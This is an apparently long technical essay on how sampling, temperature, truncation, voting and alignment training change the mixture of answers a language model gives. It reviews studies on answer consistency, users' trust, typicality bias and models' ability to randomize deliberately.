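These models date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. The measure is also strict. A model that favours the same party 19 times out of 20 counts as unstable, though asking it twice would give different answers only about 10 percent of the time. For GPT-4o and Gemini, a disproportionate number of the unstable questions had nearly unanimous answers like this. A split of 14 to 6 is more serious, because asking twice would then give different answers 42 percent of the time.

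A legal expert who read pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound analysis in any, only differences in the weight given to each argument. That makes the inconsistency harder to spot, since a client who sees one competent analysis has no reason to suspect that the next would favour the other side. Only 24 questions produced conflicting verdicts from all three models, so the instability was mostly peculiar to each model. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested newer models on what ordinary words in legal texts mean and also found their judgments unstable.

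The appeals judges also disagreed about these cases, but nothing in the experiment connects the randomness in a model's answers, such as a 14 to 6 split, with the share of lawyers on each side.

Developers can reduce such inconsistency without changing the probability of any answer. Software can sample a token by adding a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and taking the token with the highest total. This is equivalent to ordinary sampling if the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution. Software normally uses new random numbers for each response, but in *Waste Not, Want Not*, de Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore (2025) reuse the same ones.

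Suppose a model chooses among three one-word answers, with probabilities of 1/3 each under one wording of a question and 40, 30 and 30 percent under another. If the model draws separately for each wording, the two answers match 33 percent of the time. If both draws use the same random numbers, the answers match 93 percent of the time, according to a formula that de Mijolla and colleagues prove.

The gains for full responses were much smaller. The researchers tested four small models on 300 questions and a rewording of each. Sharing random numbers and averaging a model's predictions over several rewordings made the responses up to about 10 percent more similar. Still, the technique shows that a lottery doesn't need a new draw for every request. If all users share the random numbers, the developer in effect makes one draw for everybody. If each user keeps their own, that user gets consistent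 answers, but answers may differ between users.

### How users react

People tend to treat inconsistent answers as a warning. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. One participant trusted ChatGPT less because it answered simple questions inconsistently.

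The researchers then ran an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult questions with help from a fictional assistant named Theta. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it didn't or when there was no explanation.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports related effects, also with an assistant called Theta. When Theta was inconsistent, participants' average confidence in their own answers fell from 5.24 to 4.68, and their rating of how well Theta justified its answer fell from 5.42 to 4.20. Their accuracy did not reliably change.

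Both experiments showed people contradictions, which a user who sees only one draw of a lottery would never notice. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) came closer to revealing the lottery in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*. They showed 19 students and teaching staff either one or ten GPT-4 responses to a question, and asked them to imagine they had asked the model the same question ten times. The number of responses had no statistically significant effect on trust, workload or how human the model seemed, but a study this small could easily miss an effect.

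In interviews, participants said that agreement among the ten responses made the model seem reliable. That agreement can mislead them. One puzzle asked which of three girls has an elder brother. Keira and Clarissa have brothers, Olive has a sister, Keira is the eldest child in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs. Only Clarissa can have an elder brother, but eight of the ten responses that the researchers print begin by naming Keira. A model that always gave its most common answer would have been consistently wrong, and the variation was the user's best clue that there was a problem.

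At present, when an assistant changes its answer to the same question, users have reason to check the facts or suspect that the question is a close call. A changed answer would be less informative if developers also deliberately varied answers to reflect disagreements among annotators, because users could not tell whether the model lacked knowledge or the public was divided. The assistant would have to explain which.

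### Where variation belongs

How much consistency matters depends on the subject, and often only part of an answer needs to be consistent. Dhingra's framework of April 2026 judges variation by the purpose of a task and allows one question to have several purposes. Someone who asks how to manage severe chronic pain needs the same facts about drug interactions and the same warnings about dangerous doses every time, but may benefit from hearing about a range of treatments.

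Answers can differ in form even when the facts or the reasoning must stay the same. For example, two programs can be written differently and do the same job. Dhingra adds that a model should apply safety limits consistently, including when a user rewords a request or disguises it as role-play.

Businesses often need the same uniformity for legal reasons. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) cites company policies explained to new employees, warranty terms and financial disclosures as examples. If a bank's assistant describes the charges on an account differently to two customers, one of them may have been misinformed, and having had an equal chance of a correct answer does little to help that customer.

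Consistency between users has almost no value in creative work. Writers who ask for story ideas usually want something other than what everyone else gets, and if they ask again, they probably want a new idea. Consistency still matters within a conversation, because a character named Maria in the first chapter should not become Elena in the second. For recommendations and other matters of taste, Dhingra suggests balancing a user's known preferences with something new.

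Contested values are the hardest case. Dhingra is concerned about erasing the views of some groups, but avoiding this doesn't require a lottery. The framework distinguishes variety across repeated responses from variety within a single response, and either can represent a range of views. An assistant can set out the main positions on abortion for every user. If it instead picks a position at random and recommends it, its answers represent the public only across thousands of conversations, which no user sees together. This approach is also open to Dworkin's objection, because users with the same question get opposite moral advice for no reason that applies to them. Dhingra's framework alone cannot settle whether to use a lottery, because it does not say how to resolve conflicts between aims.

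### What developers ask of their models

In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI says the facts in an answer to an objective question should not depend on how the user phrases the question. It gives the model more latitude on subjective questions, but says the model should not change its position merely to agree with the user.

Anthropic's constitution, the equivalent document for its Claude models, comes closer to the idea of a policy over many people. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic writes that Claude's decisions about how to respond are more like policies than individual choices, because people with different needs and intentions send it messages. Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and ask which way of responding would be best overall.

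Even if the people who send a message differ in what they want and in what they would do with the answer, the best policy may still be to give them all the same response rather than hold a lottery. Anthropic gives the example of a task so dangerous that Claude should refuse it even if only one sender in a million would use the answer to harm others. As with lock-picking, answering a random third of the requests would not help, since the dangerous sender could ask again.

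## Does sampling preserve the mixture that training aimed at?

Even if training gives each answer exactly the probability the developer intended, users may receive a different mixture, because the software that generates text often changes the token probabilities before each draw. Some products also draw several responses and show only one. In practice, ordinary training narrows a model's answers so much that little of the intended mixture may remain.

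### What temperature does to the shares

If a model gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$, software running at temperature $T$ draws that token with probability

$$q_i=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Higher temperatures make them more equal, while lower ones favour the most likely token. At 0, which the formula reaches only as a limit, the software always picks the most likely token. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) calls temperature one of the simplest and most widely used ways to trade quality against variety.

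The table applies the formula to two mixtures of one-token answers. The second is the Nash policy for the earlier cycle with unequal majorities, in which R beats B, B beats G and G beats R.

| Temperature | Shares of 50, 30 and 20% | Nash policy (B, R, G) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.5, 32.2, 26.3% | 41.8, 34.1, 24.1% |
| 1 | 50, 30, 20% | 50, 33.3, 16.7% |
| 0.5 | 65.8, 23.7, 10.5% | 64.3, 28.6, 7.1% |
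| 0 (greedy) | 100, 0, 0% | 100, 0, 0% |

The Nash policy gives G often enough that it doesn't lose to a rival that always gives R. At temperature 0.5 it gives G too rarely, and people prefer the rival's answer 52 percent of the time. The lottery users receive is therefore no longer maximal, even though training got the probabilities right.

Equal shares stay equal at every temperature above 0, so the one-third mixture in the colour puzzle is unusually robust to changes in temperature. Lotteries that follow the shares of opinion change most when a minority is small. For example, at temperature 0.5, a 90 to 10 split becomes 98.8 to 1.2.

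### One answer, several openings

Developers and users care about whole answers, but temperature acts on individual tokens. Suppose answer A has a 60 percent probability, split equally among three opening words, and answer B has a 40 percent probability and always starts with the same word. Suppose also that the first word determines which answer the response gives.

Greedy decoding always gives B, because B's opening has a probability of 40 percent and each of A's three openings has only 20 percent. At temperature 0.5, A's openings have a combined weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12 and B's has a weight of 0.4² = 0.16, so the model gives B 57 percent of the time. Lowering the temperature has made the less likely answer the more likely one. Raising the temperature to 2 instead increases A's share from 60 percent to 68 percent.

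If every response instead began with "My answer is" and then named A or B in a single token, sampling at temperature 0.5 would raise A's share from 60 to 69 percent. The same trained mixture can thus produce A 43 or 69 percent of the time, depending on differences in phrasing that people did not vote on.

Applying the formula to the probability of each complete response would not solve this, because A's probability would still be divided among several wordings. It also gives different results from the token-by-token method. Suppose half of all responses begin with "Red" and continue in one fixed way, and the other half begin with "Blue" and continue in ten equally likely ways. At a temperature of 0.5, the token-by-token method leaves red and blue at 50 percent each, because their first tokens are equally likely. Applying the formula to complete responses squares their probabilities, which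 gives red a weight of 0.25 and the ten blue responses a combined weight of 10 × 0.05² = 0.025, so red gets 91 percent.

Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski analyse this gap in *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature* (2026). The two methods give identical results if every candidate token leaves the same amount of variation in the text that follows, and nearly identical results if the amounts are similar. The amounts are not similar for a model that can answer either in one word or at length.

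### Cutting off rare answers and voting among samples

Most software can also exclude unlikely tokens. Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) describe the common methods in *Control the Temperature*. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, adds tokens in order of probability until their total exceeds a threshold $p$. Min-p sampling sets its cutoff relative to the probability of the most likely token. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

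These methods exclude nonsense because it has low probability, and they can exclude a minority's answer for the same reason. With $p = 0.9$, if one answer has a probability of 92 percent and another has 8 percent, the first alone exceeds the threshold, so the second never appears.

Temperature and nucleus sampling can together remove an answer that neither would remove alone. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, used $T = 0.6$ and $p = 0.9$ in some of their tests to match standard benchmarking practice. If the software applies temperature first, these settings change the Nash policy's shares to 59.9 percent for B, 30.5 percent for R and 9.6 percent for G. B and R total just over 90 percent, so nucleus sampling removes G, even though G may have the most first choices. The remaining mixture loses to a policy that always gives R, because R beats B. Any mixture of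 only two answers from the cycle loses in the same way to whichever of the two beats the other.

Some systems draw many responses and return the most common answer. This helps with mathematics, where errors vary more than correct answers do, but it turns a lottery into a majority decision. If each draw gives A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, the vote comes out as follows.

| Number of draws | Chance that A wins the vote |
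|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 11 | 75% |
| 25 | 85% |
| 101 | 98% |

Yang and colleagues observed this effect in several Llama models, drawing 200 responses per question on science and mathematics. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the standard deviation of accuracy fell from 16.4 points with one response to 5.1 with a vote among 16. Voting is meant to reduce variation on such questions, but it would also remove a deliberate mixture. So would software that scored several responses and always showed the one with the highest score.

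Voting and greedy decoding can also give different answers. In the example with three openings, a large vote almost always gives A, because it counts answers, while greedy decoding always gives B.

### How training narrows the choice

So far we have assumed that the model has the intended probabilities. Much evidence suggests that models concentrate their probability on far fewer responses after alignment training than untuned base models do.

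Yang and colleagues measure this with the *branching factor*:

$$B=\exp\!\left(\frac{H}{N}\right)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the model's responses, a measure of how unpredictable they are, and $N$ is their length in tokens. A branching factor of 3 means that each token is, on average, as unpredictable as a roll of a fair three-sided die. The researchers compared base and aligned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 by drawing 50 responses per prompt on tasks that included exam questions, news writing and stories.

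Alignment reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall. The reduction could be much larger at the start of a response, from 12 to 1.2. If only two tokens were possible, a branching factor of 1.2 would mean that one had a probability of about 95 percent.

The factor also tended to fall as a response went on, in both base and aligned models. When the researchers replaced the model's earlier text with random tokens, the factor jumped and then fell again. Much of the decline therefore comes from the model conditioning on its own text. This means a choice between answers usually has to happen early. When the researchers made one model branch off again at the 25th or 200th token of its reasoning, accuracy dropped sharply.

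Even so, a low branching factor does not prove that a lottery has collapsed. If 99 tokens of a 100-token response are certain and the other is red, blue or green with equal probability, the branching factor is only 1.011, but sampling still preserves the colour mixture exactly. To test a mixture, someone has to group the responses by the answer they give and count each group.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave GPT-4o descriptions of survey respondents and asked it multiple-choice questions from Pew opinion surveys, with 50 calls per respondent-question pair at temperature 1. Each description specified race, sex, age, education, income and party, so it fits many real people, who would not all answer alike. For 57 percent of the pairs, the model gave the same answer in all 50 calls. For 80 percent, one answer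 appeared in more than 90 percent of calls.

Fine-tuning on example answers and preference training both contribute to the narrowing. In one open set of checkpoints, Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning reduced the branching factor for stories from 4.05 to 2.35, and two kinds of preference training each reduced it further, to 2.17. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2, another open model, preference training caused a larger drop than fine-tuning did. A model may therefore have lost much of its variety before Nash training starts, and the KL penalty then keeps it close to that narrowed reference model.

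Later training stages can also undo a mixture that an earlier stage achieved. When Jang and colleagues gave OLMo-2 models target proportions to reproduce, the average error (0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap) rose after every stage, from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32, 0.41 and finally 0.44. More training alone did not cause the rise. A Qwen model trained further on ordinary code and text had an error of 0.17, slightly lower than its base model's 0.20, while the instruction-tuned version had an error of 0.54.

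### Why a higher temperature rarely restores the mixture

Narrowing resembles the effect of a low temperature, but undoing it by raising the temperature can require a setting far outside the usual range. On some of Jang and colleagues' tasks, GPT-4o's odds for one token over the next were about $e^{14}$, or 1.2 million to one. Temperature divides the exponent, so producing a 70 to 30 split, which has odds of $e^{0.85}$, would take a temperature of about 17. The service allowed a maximum of 2, at which the odds would still be about 1,100 to one.

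A higher temperature also makes every other token in the vocabulary more likely relative to A. Suppose A has a probability of 97 percent, B has 2.9 percent, and 100,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.1 percent equally. At temperature 2, B gains on A, but the unsuitable tokens together get about 90 percent of the probability. Real models do not spread the remainder this evenly, but the danger is the same.

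Verine and colleagues study this problem using *precision*, the share of generated text that is plausible under a reference distribution, and *recall*, the share of the reference distribution that the generated text covers. They prove that, under mild conditions in a simplified model, recall eventually falls as temperature rises, often after an initial gain. They propose changing the training loss to reward coverage, then using a lower temperature where precision matters more. Similarly, *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* reports that changing the sampling settings or the prompt was not enough to undo the narrowing in book reviews and code.

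When a model's probabilities are already concentrated, moderately raising or lowering the temperature may make little difference. Yang and colleagues moved several models from $T = 0.6$ and $p = 0.9$ to $T = 1$ with no truncation. On science and mathematics questions, the accuracy of Llama-3-70B-Instruct fell by 3 percent, while that of its base model fell by 19 percent. They describe changes below 10 percent as typical of aligned models, but the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 20 percent, so a developer cannot assume that sampling settings no longer matter once a model is aligned.

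### Annotators' taste for the typical

Preference data may itself cause some of the narrowing. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that annotators favour familiar, predictable text even when it is no better, which they call *typicality bias*. They tested this on 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. When two responses had the same correctness rating, people tended to rate the one to which a base model assigned a higher probability as more helpful. This held with two different base models.

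Zhang and colleagues model the reward as a response's real usefulness plus a bonus for typicality, with some noise. The bonus is the logarithm of the response's probability under the reference model, multiplied by a number $\alpha$ that measures the strength of the bias. Their estimates of $\alpha$ were 0.57 and 0.65. If RLHF uses a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy among equally useful responses is

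$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

This has the same form as the temperature formula, with a temperature of $1/\gamma$ applied to whole responses. For example, $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$ give $\gamma = 6.7$, which turns shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent into about 96.6, 3.2 and 0.2 percent. We can't use this calculation to predict how much a real model's answers narrow, because the researchers estimated $\alpha$ from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response.

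Their derivation concerns RLHF, but the bias could also affect Nash training, because it changes the votes. Suppose R beats B, B beats G and G beats R, each by 53 to 47, and R's usual wording is the most familiar. If this leads 4 percent of annotators to switch to R in each comparison, R beats B by 57 to 43 and now also beats G, by 51 to 49. This breaks the cycle, so the Nash policy always gives R.

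A preference for familiar wording distorts the result if the developer wants to know which substantive answer people prefer. In that case, annotators should compare answers written in equally familiar language. If the developer instead wants people's preferences over complete responses, a preference for familiar wording counts like any other.

### Asking the model for a distribution

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, *verbalized sampling*, needs no further training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of asking for one joke. In an illustration from *Verbalized Sampling*, five separate requests for one joke all produce the same pun, about coffee that got mugged. *Verbalized Sampling* explains that the pun recurs because it is the most likely single joke, whereas the most likely set of five contains several different jokes.

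In one experiment, researchers measured how much a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's poems differed in meaning at different stages of its training. The base model scored 45.4 percent. With ordinary requests, the score fell to 20.8 percent after fine-tuning on examples and 10.8 percent after preference training. Verbalized sampling kept it at around 30 percent, about two thirds of the base model's level.

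Much of the benefit may come from asking for several responses at once. On a four-point scale, people rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 when the model was asked for one joke at a time, 2.93 when it was asked for a list, and 3.01 when it was asked for a list with probabilities. Adding probabilities made a larger difference for poems, raising the rating from 2.07 to 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalized sampling did about the same as asking for all the answers, or worse. On simple questions with many correct answers, up to 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 92.8 percent of the possibilities with the plain request and 87.2 percent when it was also asked for probabilities.

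Verbalized sampling can also restore the base model's spread of answers, but nothing in the method restores the proportions that Nash training calls for. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a distribution over US states, its probabilities closely matched how often the states appear in a large collection of web text. California appears often in such text for reasons unrelated to whether it is a good answer.

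Models can sometimes estimate the distribution of public opinion more accurately than their sampled answers reproduce it. On 100 survey questions, Jang and colleagues reduced the average error from 0.46 to 0.22 by asking GPT-4o once for the distribution of answers instead of adding up the answers it gave as simulated individual respondents. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found the same tendency on nine tasks, except in models built to imitate human behaviour. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second when researchers sampled its answers and last when they asked it for the distribution.

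Sampled probabilities are sometimes a better guide than stated ones, however. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) found that they were better calibrated for GPT-4.1-mini but worse for GPT-5.4-nano. The stated distribution also depends heavily on which model produces it. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked models to assign probabilities to 300 airports as travel destinations. Llama models of different sizes had the same top five in fewer than 13 percent of cases, and changing the model altered the distribution more than changing the prompt did.

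### Who sets the temperature, and why 0 is not fixed

Ordinary users of a chatbot rarely see a temperature setting, and companies have recently withdrawn it from many programmers too. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 reject any request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. On Amazon's cloud service, Claude Fable 5.1, launched in September 2026, accepts only a temperature of 1, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user on OpenAI's developer forum posted an error message they got after setting a GPT-5 model's temperature to 0.1. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 accepts the setting only with reasoning turned off.

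Fixing the temperature at 1 helps preserve a lottery, because it leaves the trained token probabilities unchanged and prevents outside programmers from sharpening them. But anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can choose any temperature, so a developer who publishes the weights cannot guarantee the model's mixture of answers.

Programmers can also be wrong about which setting is in use. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to other companies' models, ignores temperature settings for Claude Opus 4.7 instead of returning an error, according to its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*. A programmer who asks for greedy decoding there gets ordinary random draws with no warning.

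Even greedy decoding does not always give the same output. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can affect the result. In common floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Servers process many users' requests together, and the number of requests in a group can change the order of the calculations. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the response may then differ. This helps explain how the models in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's legal experiment could give conflicting verdicts at temperature 0.

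Such variation is a poor substitute for a lottery, because how often each answer appears depends on server traffic and rounding, not on anyone's preferences. In the colour puzzle, where all three tokens are nearly tied, a model at temperature 0 might answer red in the morning and green in the afternoon because more people were using the service by then. Developers can largely prevent this by running the same model on the same hardware, with software that keeps the order of calculations fixed.

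### Delivering the trained probabilities

The simplest way for a developer to give users the trained mixture is to sample one response at temperature 1, without truncation, and show it without voting or scoring.

If the developer needs a lower temperature for other reasons, training can sometimes compensate. To produce shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent at temperature 0.5, the developer would train the model to give 41.5, 32.2 and 26.3 percent, which are proportional to the square roots of the desired shares. This works only when a single token decides the answer and the temperature never changes.

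Annotators compare responses to a user's question, but a chat product may add hidden instructions and details from earlier conversations to the prompt. This added text may change the model's probabilities, so the developer has to train and test with it in place.

A model that reasons before it answers may reach the same answer by many routes, and the answer's probability is the sum over all of them. No one can read that total from the first token of the visible answer, so the only practical way to estimate it is to sample many responses. Claude Opus 4.8 reasoned only when the programmer asked for it, but Anthropic turned reasoning on by default in Opus 5. A company that changed only the model's name in its software could therefore have changed the mixture of answers too.

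An auditor should count answers in the finished product, using new conversations and an ordinary account. Large distortions are easy to detect. If G should appear one time in six, 200 draws should contain about 33. A temperature of 0.5 would reduce that to about 14, which is far outside normal random variation. A smaller error, such as 15 percent instead of 16.7, is much harder to detect, because a standard test would need about 3,800 draws to catch it four times out of five.

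If the counts don't match the intended mixture, the developer can repeat the test on the model without the product's software, then on saved copies from each stage of training, to find where the mixture changed. The result for one prompt is weak evidence about the others, because another question may have more openings per answer or a stronger typicality bias. The auditor would have to test a sample of the prompts on which the model is supposed to mix answers, and repeat the tests whenever the company updates the model, its instructions or the software that serves it.

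## Can a model randomize deliberately?

A model that reasons before it answers may settle on one response during the reasoning. Its answers can still vary in the right proportions across repeated runs, in two ways. Chance differences early in the reasoning can lead to different answers, even if each piece of reasoning makes its own answer certain. Or the model can conclude that it should randomize and then deliberately choose at random. Most experiments test the second way by stating the probabilities in the prompt, asking for one choice and repeating the request many times.

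### One choice with stated probabilities

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested three open-weight models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). Foster gave each model two letters, such as J and F, and instructed it to choose one with a given probability and the other the rest of the time. Foster used nine probabilities from 1 to 99 percent, and varied the letters and their order so that a bias toward one letter or position would cancel out. The models made each choice in a new conversation. Each open-weight model made 480 choices per probability, and each commercial model made 120.

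The open-weight models randomized poorly when they had to answer immediately. When told to split evenly, Qwen chose the letter named in the instruction 67 percent of the time, Gemma 75 percent and Nemotron 81 percent. With unequal probabilities, Gemma always chose the more likely letter. Nemotron chose the named letter 56 percent of the time even when that letter's stated probability was 1 percent.

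Reasoning made the choices even less random. Across the eight unequal probabilities, a perfect sampler would choose the less likely letter 17 percent of the time. With reasoning, Gemma, Qwen, Haiku and Gemini never chose it, Luna chose it 6 times in 960, and Nemotron 46 times in 3,840. Qwen's average error doubled, from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points. A keyword search suggested that 82 percent of Nemotron's replies described the result of an imaginary random draw. If those draws had been fair and the model had followed them, it would have chosen the less likely letter more than 500 times.

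Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, found the same pattern in older models. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise, in 100 separate calls for each probability. When asked for "1" 49 percent of the time, it answered "0" almost every time, and just above 50 percent it switched to "1". Seven other models behaved similarly. At even odds Gemini strongly favoured some words, such as "sun" over "moon", but it stopped answering "sun" when the stated probability of "sun" was lowered to 49 percent.

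A model with this habit turns a proportional lottery into majority rule. If a developer told it to answer in proportion to public opinion on a question that splits the public 51 to 49, it would nearly always give the majority's answer, which is what the Nash policy does anyway. If the developer gave it the Nash probabilities for the earlier unequal cycle, it would probably always answer B, and so lose to a rival that always answers R.

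Yang and Zhang also tested models on a practical problem where they had to work out the probabilities themselves. A fragment of genetic material matches genes A and B equally well, while 1,000 other fragments clearly belong to A and 1,500 to B. To keep the totals accurate, the model should assign fragments like this one to A 40 percent of the time. All five models tested calculated the 40 percent rate in their reasoning but then almost never chose A. Over thousands of fragments, this would badly understate A's total, even though no single assignment is a mistake.

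### When the model can see its past choices

Foster also had each model make ten choices in a row with its earlier choices listed in the prompt. At even odds, five of the six models chose the named letter between 49 and 55 percent of the time, but they mostly alternated, switching letters between consecutive choices 80 to 99 percent of the time. Independent draws would switch half the time. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, compared with about 12 expected if the choices were random. With a stated probability of one third, Gemma chose the named letter exactly three times in 44 of its 48 sequences. When the odds were unequal, the commercial models still chose the more likely letter almost every time.

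Filling a quota would not necessarily be bad for users, since it produces the intended share of each answer more reliably than chance does. But an assistant in a new conversation normally has no record of what it told other people, so it can't balance its answer against earlier ones.

### Working out the mixture, then choosing one action

The models might randomize better when they have a reason to. Foster tested this with a version of matching pennies, the heads-or-tails game in Harsanyi's example, where Row tries to match Column and Column tries not to match. Row chooses Top or Bottom, and Column chooses Left or Right. Foster set Row's prize for the combination of Top and Left at two, four or eight times a base amount. In equilibrium, Row's probabilities must make Left and Right equally good for Column. Column's prizes never change, so Row should choose Top half the time, whatever Row's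 own prize is. At the largest prize, the reasoning models chose Top in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies. In an earlier experiment by Goeree and Holt, 96 percent of people did so too.

The models' reasoning shows that mathematics was rarely what kept them from randomizing. Foster read a random sample of replies, including 48 from Gemma, Qwen and Haiku. In all 48, the model calculated an equilibrium mixture, correctly in 45 cases, and then justified a single action. In one reply, Gemma noted that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then wrote "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

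This is partly justified, because every action in the mixture does equally well against an opponent who plays the equilibrium. In some replies, Gemma and Haiku broke the tie by choosing the action with higher joint earnings. The same problem could arise with a Nash policy. A model that reasons about which colour to give Carla may find all three equally defensible and break the tie the same way for everyone, even with a better source of randomness.

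Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, tested whether models choose to randomize, separately from whether they can. Two models each had seven horses of different speeds and raced them one at a time against the other's, using each horse once. Choosing among the remaining horses at random is an equilibrium strategy. Before every race, the software offered each model a randomly chosen horse, so a model could randomize just by accepting it. The weaker models mostly ignored the offer. The stronger ones accepted it mainly when the prompt stated that random play was the equilibrium, and even then they tended to stop randomizing against weak opponents whose habits they could exploit. Each pair of models played only ten tournaments per prompt, so the differences between models are uncertain.

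### Base models do better

Models are worse at randomizing after alignment training. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared Llama 3.1 base models of two sizes with four aligned versions of each. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the aligned models strongly favoured 7, while the base models spread their answers much more evenly. Truly random sequences of ten numbers most often contain three repeats. The base models' sequences also most often contained three, while the aligned models' sequences most often contained none.

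The researchers then had the models play rock-paper-scissors against a program that could read the probabilities of their next move. The 70-billion-parameter base model's loss rate exceeded its win rate by 15 percentage points. The gap was 50 points for Meta's own aligned version. Perfect randomizing would have brought the gap to zero, so the program was able to exploit both models.

Jang and colleagues varied the amount of tuning. They took the difference in weights between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, and added different amounts of it to the base. For Qwen2.5, the average error in reproducing stated proportions rose from 0.20 with none of the difference added to 0.46 with all of it and 0.52 with 125 percent.

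### Giving the model a random number

Step-by-step instructions for sampling help little if the model has to generate the starting random number itself. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78 percent of calls. On five sampling tasks, its average error was 0.48 with such instructions and 0.52 without them.

Foster gave the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. A model could then choose the named letter whenever the number was below the stated probability. The table shows the average error over the nine probabilities, in percentage points, for models that reasoned before answering. The last column shows the error that perfect sampling would produce by chance over the same number of choices.

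| Model | Without tool | With tool | Perfect sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

A model that always chose the likelier letter, and split evenly when the odds were even, would have an error of 15.4, so the first column is close to what we would expect without randomizing. The tool removed nearly all the error not due to chance.

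It worked less well in the game, where the models had to decide whether to use it. Gemma requested a number in 98 percent of decisions when Row's prize was twice the base amount, but in only 7 percent when the prize was four or eight times the base amount. An opponent playing against four of the six models could still earn about 4 to 14 percent more than the equilibrium payoff by studying their choices. For Haiku and Luna, the opponent's gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

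Whether a model can choose randomly also depends on where the random number comes from. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) let Gemini models write and run code to make a random choice. The code kept returning the same result, probably because the system reset the random number generator to the same starting point each time. Telling the models to start the generator from the current time helped, although Gemini 2.5 did not always comply. When the researchers instead put a random number in the prompt, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters could use it to choose evenly among ten digits. A developer who wants a real lottery should therefore supply the number and require the model to use it. The developer must also know the right probabilities, and nobody has worked those out for ordinary prompts.

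### Training models to match a distribution

Training can also improve the model's own sampling. This is difficult because a single answer of "red" can't be marked right or wrong without looking at the proportions over many answers. A common form of reinforcement learning generates a group of responses to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every response receives the same score for the group's proportions, none is above average and the model learns nothing.

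Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, solve this by scoring each response according to how common its answer is in the rest of the group:

$$A_i = 2\,\bigl(q(x_i)-\hat p_{-i}(x_i)\bigr)$$

Here $q(x_i)$ is the target probability of the answer in response $i$, and $\hat p_{-i}(x_i)$ is the share of the other responses that give the same answer. Suppose each colour should appear a third of the time, but two thirds of the other responses are red. Another red response scores 2(1/3 − 2/3) = −2/3, while a green response scores +2/3 if no other response is green. Training then makes red less common and green more common.

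The researchers applied this to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a very small model, and measured how much of the error beyond sampling noise it removed. It removed 79 percent for all but one family of the mathematical distributions used in training, and 36 percent on five families the model had never seen. In a separate run, they trained the model on draws of coloured balls and on survey answers from different countries. This removed 80 to 92 percent of this error on new prompts of the same kinds and 61 to 72 percent on an unseen task about book preferences. It removed 56 to 69 percent when the prompt left out the probabilities and the model had to infer them, for example from a respondent's country.

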